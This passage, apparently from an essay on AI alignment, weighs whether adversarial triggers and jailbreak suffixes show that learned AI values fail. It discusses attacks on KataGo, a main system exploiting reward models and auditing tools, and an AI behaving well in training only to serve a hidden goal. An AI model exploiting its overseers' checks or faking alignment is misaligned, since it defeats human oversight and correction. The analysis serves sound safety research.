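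The wide margin may be hard to keep. An AI with a small task can stay well away from catastrophe, but if its task is to help prevent a nuclear war, nearly every decision affects the risk of catastrophe, and many small misjudgements in the same direction could together cause one.

Davis thinks that image experiments since 2018 favour Christiano. Researchers attacking an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits had to make changes that a person would recognise, such as erasing part of a 9's loop to turn it into a 4. Davis gives even more weight to the finding by Gaziv and colleagues that pictures altered to fool adversarially trained networks also change what people see. He concludes that removing the errors "may prove to be feasible after all", but adds that such classifiers still fail against other kinds of attack.

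The results for text are more mixed. Suffixes still worked nearly one time in five on a Llama 2 model after deeper safety training, but the same search found no failures in a reward model after two rounds of adversarial training.

Evidence from the game of Go is less encouraging. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, describes attacks on KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. FAR AI's researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. A later opponent won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are enough for it to play at a strongly superhuman level. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but neither this adversarial practice nor its superhuman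 skill removed the weakness.

These results show that a system can train against one capable adversary for a very long time and still be vulnerable to another. They don't refute Christiano, who never claimed that skill alone would be enough.

### What adversarial training for values would require

Adversarial training might not carry over to values even if it worked perfectly for pictures. In a comment on Davis's essay, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, points out that the method needs two things that are hard to supply for values.

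Adversarial training requires a list of the changes an adversary may make and the right answer for each altered case. For pictures, researchers allow small changes to each pixel, and they can reuse the original label because a slightly altered picture of a dog is still a dog. If the adversary is a superintelligent AI rearranging the world to suit its learned judgement, they would apparently have to allow every change. They also couldn't safely reuse the original answer, because no one knows a measure of distance between possible futures that guarantees that nearby futures are equally good. A small change to a society's laws, or to what its inhabitants can feel, might determine whether that future is good.

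Developers could ask people to judge each case instead. Dai replies that this would be slow and expensive, because current methods need so many examples, and that people's judgements of strange futures may be wrong. He also suspects that adversarial training only teaches a network to give less weight to particular features, which leaves it exposed to attacks the training didn't include.

Another commenter answers that some differences between networks and people shrink as networks grow. When the shape and texture in an image point to different objects, people go by shape 96% of the time. Older image networks relied much more on texture, but one with 22 billion weights went by shape 87% of the time. It is unclear whether size alone caused this, since researchers had also been trying to reduce the difference directly. The result also concerns familiar objects, for which the right answer is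 easy to find.

Dai's difficulty about labels seems more serious. A developer can improve a poor list of attacks by adding new ones, as security engineers do, but extra training doesn't help if nobody can say which answers are right.

### Having values and maximizing a score

Undetected errors matter less if a capable AI does not search for whatever its judgement rates highest. By analogy, if an examiner gives full marks to any answer that contains a certain phrase, a physics student who wants the highest possible mark has every reason to find and use the phrase. A student who wants to understand physics has no such reason, even if their idea of understanding is also imperfect.

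Critics of the pessimistic argument think that a well-trained AI could resemble the student who wants to understand. They describe a value as something that influences decisions in certain situations, as a liking for sweets might send someone into a shop. Two people can both like sweets even if their likings differ in detail and neither liking would give sensible guidance in every conceivable situation. The liking guides each person's search for shops, but neither person searches for whatever would stimulate it most strongly.

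An AI that can reason about its own thinking would have a further reason to avoid fooling itself. Suppose it wants to make diamonds and considers searching for a plan so persuasive that it would approve the plan regardless of the results. It can predict that this search would probably lead to fewer diamonds, so it has a reason not to start.

This reply counts against alignment proposals that divide an AI into a part that proposes plans and a part that grades them, with the proposer aiming only at high grades. A capable proposer then has a strong incentive to exploit the grader. The problem would arise even if the goal were as simple as planting flowers, because some possible plans would still earn a high grade without any flowers being planted. On this view, the problem comes from the design and has little to do with how complicated human values are.

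But the reply describes how an AI with values would behave and doesn't explain how to give it those values. The protection against self-deception also covers only errors the AI can foresee. The AI can tell that searching for persuasive plans is a bad idea, but if it mistakes a bad outcome for a good one, it has no reason to be suspicious.

### Would a diamond maker make fakes?

Both sides have used diamonds to examine that last case. Suppose developers train an AI to make diamonds, and it learns a concept of diamonds that correctly classifies every object it meets in training. The concept also covers a kind of fake that the AI has never seen and that is much easier to make in large quantities. The question is whether the AI will end up making fakes.

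The pessimists say that it will. In a common design, one part of the AI proposes actions, another predicts their results, and a third, the value function, scores the results. The AI then takes the action with the best score. Since it can make far more fakes than diamonds, a plan to make fakes scores higher, and a good enough planner will find it. From the developers' point of view, the planning acts as an adversary to the value function, even though no part of the AI intends harm and the AI scores the plan as an excellent way to make diamonds. Corrections during training remove the errors that the AI could reach there, but a new environment makes others reachable.

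The critics answer that agents don't use planning this way. A person who wants to visit a bar plans a route to the bar, not a way to produce the highest possible rating in their own head. An AI trained on real diamonds would likewise use its planner for tasks such as finding better ways to grow diamond crystals. It would accept a fake diamond if someone handed it one, but making fakes takes different steps from making diamonds. Training never rewarded those steps, and when the AI looks up how people make diamonds, it will find instructions for making real ones.

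The pessimists reply that intelligent agents do more than repeat what earned rewards in the past. Someone who values saving lives may decide that the best way is to freeze people's heads and later run their minds on a computer, though their upbringing never rewarded anything similar. A capable AI could think of fakes in the same way. The example shows that a value can lead to very unfamiliar plans. It is less clear that the plan is an error, because the person might endorse it after careful thought, and people disagree about whether it would save anyone.

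The critics also use an analogy from image generation. Suppose a program that has learned to draw faces produces 10,000 pictures, and a classifier that is easy to fool picks the five that look most like faces. All five will almost certainly be faces, because the program hardly ever draws a non-face that would fool the classifier. But a search that adjusts the pixels directly to raise the classifier's score will soon produce something that isn't a face. In the formula for picking a bad plan, $q$ is tiny for the face program, so even a large $N$ adds little risk. When the score guides the search, $q$ grows as the search proceeds.

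The two sides therefore differ over one premise: whether the AI plans in order to get a high score from its own judgement, or whether that judgement only influences which plans it thinks of and prefers. They mostly agree that a planner aiming at the score needs a judgement without exploitable errors, and they also agree that a learned concept of diamonds may be imperfect.

The answer probably depends on how developers build a system. A Go program that scores positions with a network and searches for the most promising move is close to the pessimists' picture. So is a chatbot that generates many answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest. A language model that writes one reply without using a score is closer to the critics' picture. But its training may still have searched for high scores, and reinforcement learning can exploit an error in a reward model even if the trained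 model never searches for errors itself.

Nonsense triggers are evidence that learned judgements have the kind of errors the argument requires, since some gibberish scores far above GPT-5's answers. They provide almost no evidence about what planning aims at, because in trigger experiments researchers or their software do the searching and the model only receives the result.

### Models that describe human values well

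Since GPT-4 appeared in 2023, optimists have had another argument. Early writing on AI risk often used stories about machines that followed instructions literally, such as an enchanted broom that floods a room because its owner told it to fill a cauldron. GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and its judgments of whether an outcome was good or bad were about as sensible as an ordinary person's. So developers now have a usable function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a reasonable human verdict on it, which many people had expected to be hard to obtain.

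Defenders of this claim distinguish between specifying what people value and getting an AI to pursue it, and argue only that the first has turned out to be easier than expected. They do not say that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes or that alignment is solved. Some add that the verdicts hold up under nearly all the variations that come up in practice, as long as nobody is trying to break them.

Pessimists reply that they always expected a superintelligent AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty is making it care about them. They think the complexity of values matters because it makes it hard for developers to give an AI the right goals, and that knowing about human values doesn't by itself give the AI those goals.

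The pessimists also give a reason why an AI should learn what people value more easily than it comes to care about it. If an AI has false beliefs about chemistry or human psychology, its predictions fail, and training corrects the beliefs. But an AI that wants to compute digits of pi can be just as good a chemist as one that wants people to flourish, so success at chemistry does not correct the goal. The optimists answer that developers can correct behaviour as directly as predictions. If half of the training examples test whether a model does the right thing, the wrong preferences would lower its score as much as false beliefs would. The pessimists reply that training corrects only what the AI does. An AI with an unrelated goal would behave equally well if it had worked out that good behaviour in training served that goal.

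Trigger evidence matters mainly for the optimists' qualification that a model's judgment is reliable when nobody is trying to break it. A judge with that kind of reliability can advise people, filter ordinary requests and grade ordinary answers. But if developers use a powerful search to find whatever the judge rates highest, the search amounts to an attempt to break it, and the qualification no longer covers the case. Results on reward models and on language models used as judges show that a judge can be reliable in ordinary use and still make severe errors under search. This weakens the claim that developers already have a specification they could safely maximize, but not the claim that models understand ordinary moral questions.

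Triggers provide much less evidence about whether a model that knows what is harmful also cares about it. A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply when the suffix is added, but it refuses the same request without the suffix, so its knowledge of harm normally does influence what it does. The pessimists are worried about an AI that knows about harm and does not care, and such an AI would comply with plain harmful requests too. Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK AISI case is closer to what they have in mind, since no optimized string was involved and the model could say, when asked, that the attack was harmful.

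### Alignment methods that depend on other models

FAR AI sees the greatest danger in the models that developers use to train and check an AI. It calls these models "helpers" and the AI they help align the "main system". Helpers include reward models and tools that inspect a network for signs of deception. If the main system can exploit its helpers, it may end up misaligned and still pass every check.

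FAR AI's researchers used their own judgement to rate several methods by how easily the main system could exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have to do so.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Oversight by other models, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
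| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating a model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system has the most incentive to exploit the helper when it is trained to increase the helper's score. Training alone may produce this exploitation, without anyone intending it. Imitation is safer because the system learns to match examples and gains nothing from fooling a judge, but its ability tends to stop at about human level. Auditing tools are harder to exploit as long as developers don't train against them. Even then, if a laboratory changes its training and tries again each time an expensive model fails an audit, it is in effect searching for a model that passes, which creates some pressure to exploit the tools.

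FAR AI argues that an exploitable main system, such as a chatbot that complies because of a suffix, need not be dangerous if it is otherwise aligned, especially if it can improve itself and repair the weakness. An exploitable helper, such as a reward model, is worse because its errors can shape what the main system learns to do. By this reasoning, gibberish that fools a reward model should worry us more than gibberish that fools a chatbot, although chatbot suffixes have had far more publicity.

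An AI with good intentions can still be dangerous if others can trick it into acting against those intentions, and this danger is greater than the argument implies. A government or criminal group might be willing to spend heavily on finding the right input. FAR AI partly acknowledges the danger when it discusses a world where nobody ever solves the problem.

In March 2023, FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It set a fairly low bar, counting the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Because it considered a timely solution unlikely, it recommended more work on alignment methods that tolerate faulty helpers. The estimates are subjective and more than three years old, but the recommendation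 doesn't depend on the exact figures.

### Conflicts between norms

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) offers a different diagnosis, from philosophy. Developers commonly teach language models three norms that can conflict: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness when a user asks for help with a crime. Millière argues that most attacks work by exploiting such conflicts, for example by making the case for helping look stronger.

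People face similar tactics from fraudsters, and often resist them by thinking about which norm matters more. Millière argues that language models cannot do this robustly. Their training reinforces shallow dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain prompts. He finds that models trained to reason before answering still have this problem and may have new weaknesses.

Nonsense suffixes support Millière's claim about shallow dispositions better than the claim that attacks exploit a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Gibberish gives no reason to think that helping has become more important, so it does not exploit the conflict in the way that a clever excuse does. Anyone who weighed helpfulness against harmlessness would reach the same conclusion with or without the string. When a model's answer changes anyway, that suggests its refusal did not rest on such weighing. The conflict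 may still play a part, because the request already inclines the model to help, and a string that weakens the opposing tendency could be enough to make it comply.

Training also affects how shallow the dispositions are. Kim and Kim found this when they removed the stock apology from refusals, though even their better models fell well short of deliberation.

Millière defines alignment as behaving in accordance with norms, to avoid having to decide whether a language model could have moral values at all. Under that definition, a model that complies because of a suffix is misaligned, at least for that reply, regardless of what it cares about or whether it cares about anything. This matters when others cite his conclusion, because the argument that nonsense strings reveal values gone wrong depends on what an AI would pursue, which a behavioural definition doesn't establish.

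### Human values on extreme inputs

These arguments all use human judgement as the standard for machines, but Dai suggests that people's values, as their brains implement them, may also fail on some inputs. Evolution and upbringing shaped those values for a narrow range of situations, so there is no particular reason to expect sensible judgements about a future full of altered minds or about an argument that a superintelligent AI has designed to persuade.

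There is some, though limited, evidence that people may also be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Altered pictures can change which animal people see, although this concerns perception, not values. FAR AI gives the example of cults, whose members have sometimes given up their possessions, freedom and even their lives after other people manipulated them. Those manipulators had ordinary human abilities and could not try millions of messages on a copy of their target.

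People have some protection that an image classifier lacks. They can notice when an intuition and a chain of reasoning disagree, stop, and ask someone else. Groups of people have also extended their judgement to situations none of their ancestors faced. But these safeguards can fail together, as when someone reasons carefully towards a conclusion they already wanted to reach, and a very persuasive argument can still be wrong.

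If Dai is right, developers can't solve the problem by making an AI defer to people in difficult cases. Even while trying to help people, the AI might lead them to endorse things they would now reject, just by asking them questions their judgement can't handle, and it would then learn from their answers.

The same observation also supports critics of the pessimistic argument. A person who could be talked into joining a cult may still love their children and keep their promises. We don't usually conclude that people never had values just because some sequence of words would make them act against those values. In some arguments about language models, one successful string is enough to show that the model never had real values, but probably no person would meet that standard either. Values can evidently guide a person's life even if some inputs would override them, as long as nothing is searching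 hard for those inputs.

### From a failed refusal to a failed value

That leaves the question of whether the trigger experiments themselves support a conclusion about values. When a suffix stops a model from refusing to help with a crime, the model gives the help the user asked for. It doesn't start to pursue the crime itself, and if the next user asks how to prevent the same crime, it will presumably help with that too. The harmful aim comes from the user, and the model behaves like an overly obedient assistant. In the agent experiments of Hofer and colleagues, gibberish helped redirect a model's actions, but the new aim came from a readable instruction that the researchers had hidden.

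Refusal also seems to be fairly separate from the rest of what a model has learned. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the refusal direction as a single point of failure in many models and recommends spreading refusal over several independent pathways. If one direction controls refusal, then suppressing it gives us little evidence about anything else the model has learned, including any broader tendency to treat people well. But it also suggests that no such tendency produces a refusal when the usual mechanism fails, whereas a person who cared about the victim would have more than one reason to refuse.

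One argument for generalizing from refusals to other trained behaviours is that developers test refusals more thoroughly than almost any other behaviour. If refusals still break so easily, behaviours that the same methods produced with less testing should be at least as fragile. The argument has some force, but it depends on why refusals break. Much of their weakness comes from the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues described, which mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A tendency to give honest advice shows throughout a reply, so training has many more chances to shape it. That tendency may be fragile for other reasons, and researchers would have to test it separately.

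Evidence about what a model would pursue has to come from situations where it has a choice. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) distinguishes the values a model expresses by itself from those it expresses because a prompt tells it to, and a trigger, like a prompt, is an outside influence. A more informative experiment would give a model long tasks with several acceptable ways to proceed, add optimized strings that contain no instruction, and record its choices. A consistent shift towards some other goal would be evidence about what the model can come to pursue, while a mere decline in the quality of its work would indicate a fault.

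Reward models connect nonsense strings to values more directly. A suffix affects the replies to the requests it accompanies, whereas a reward model error that is exploited during training can change how the assistant treats every user, including those who never type anything unusual.
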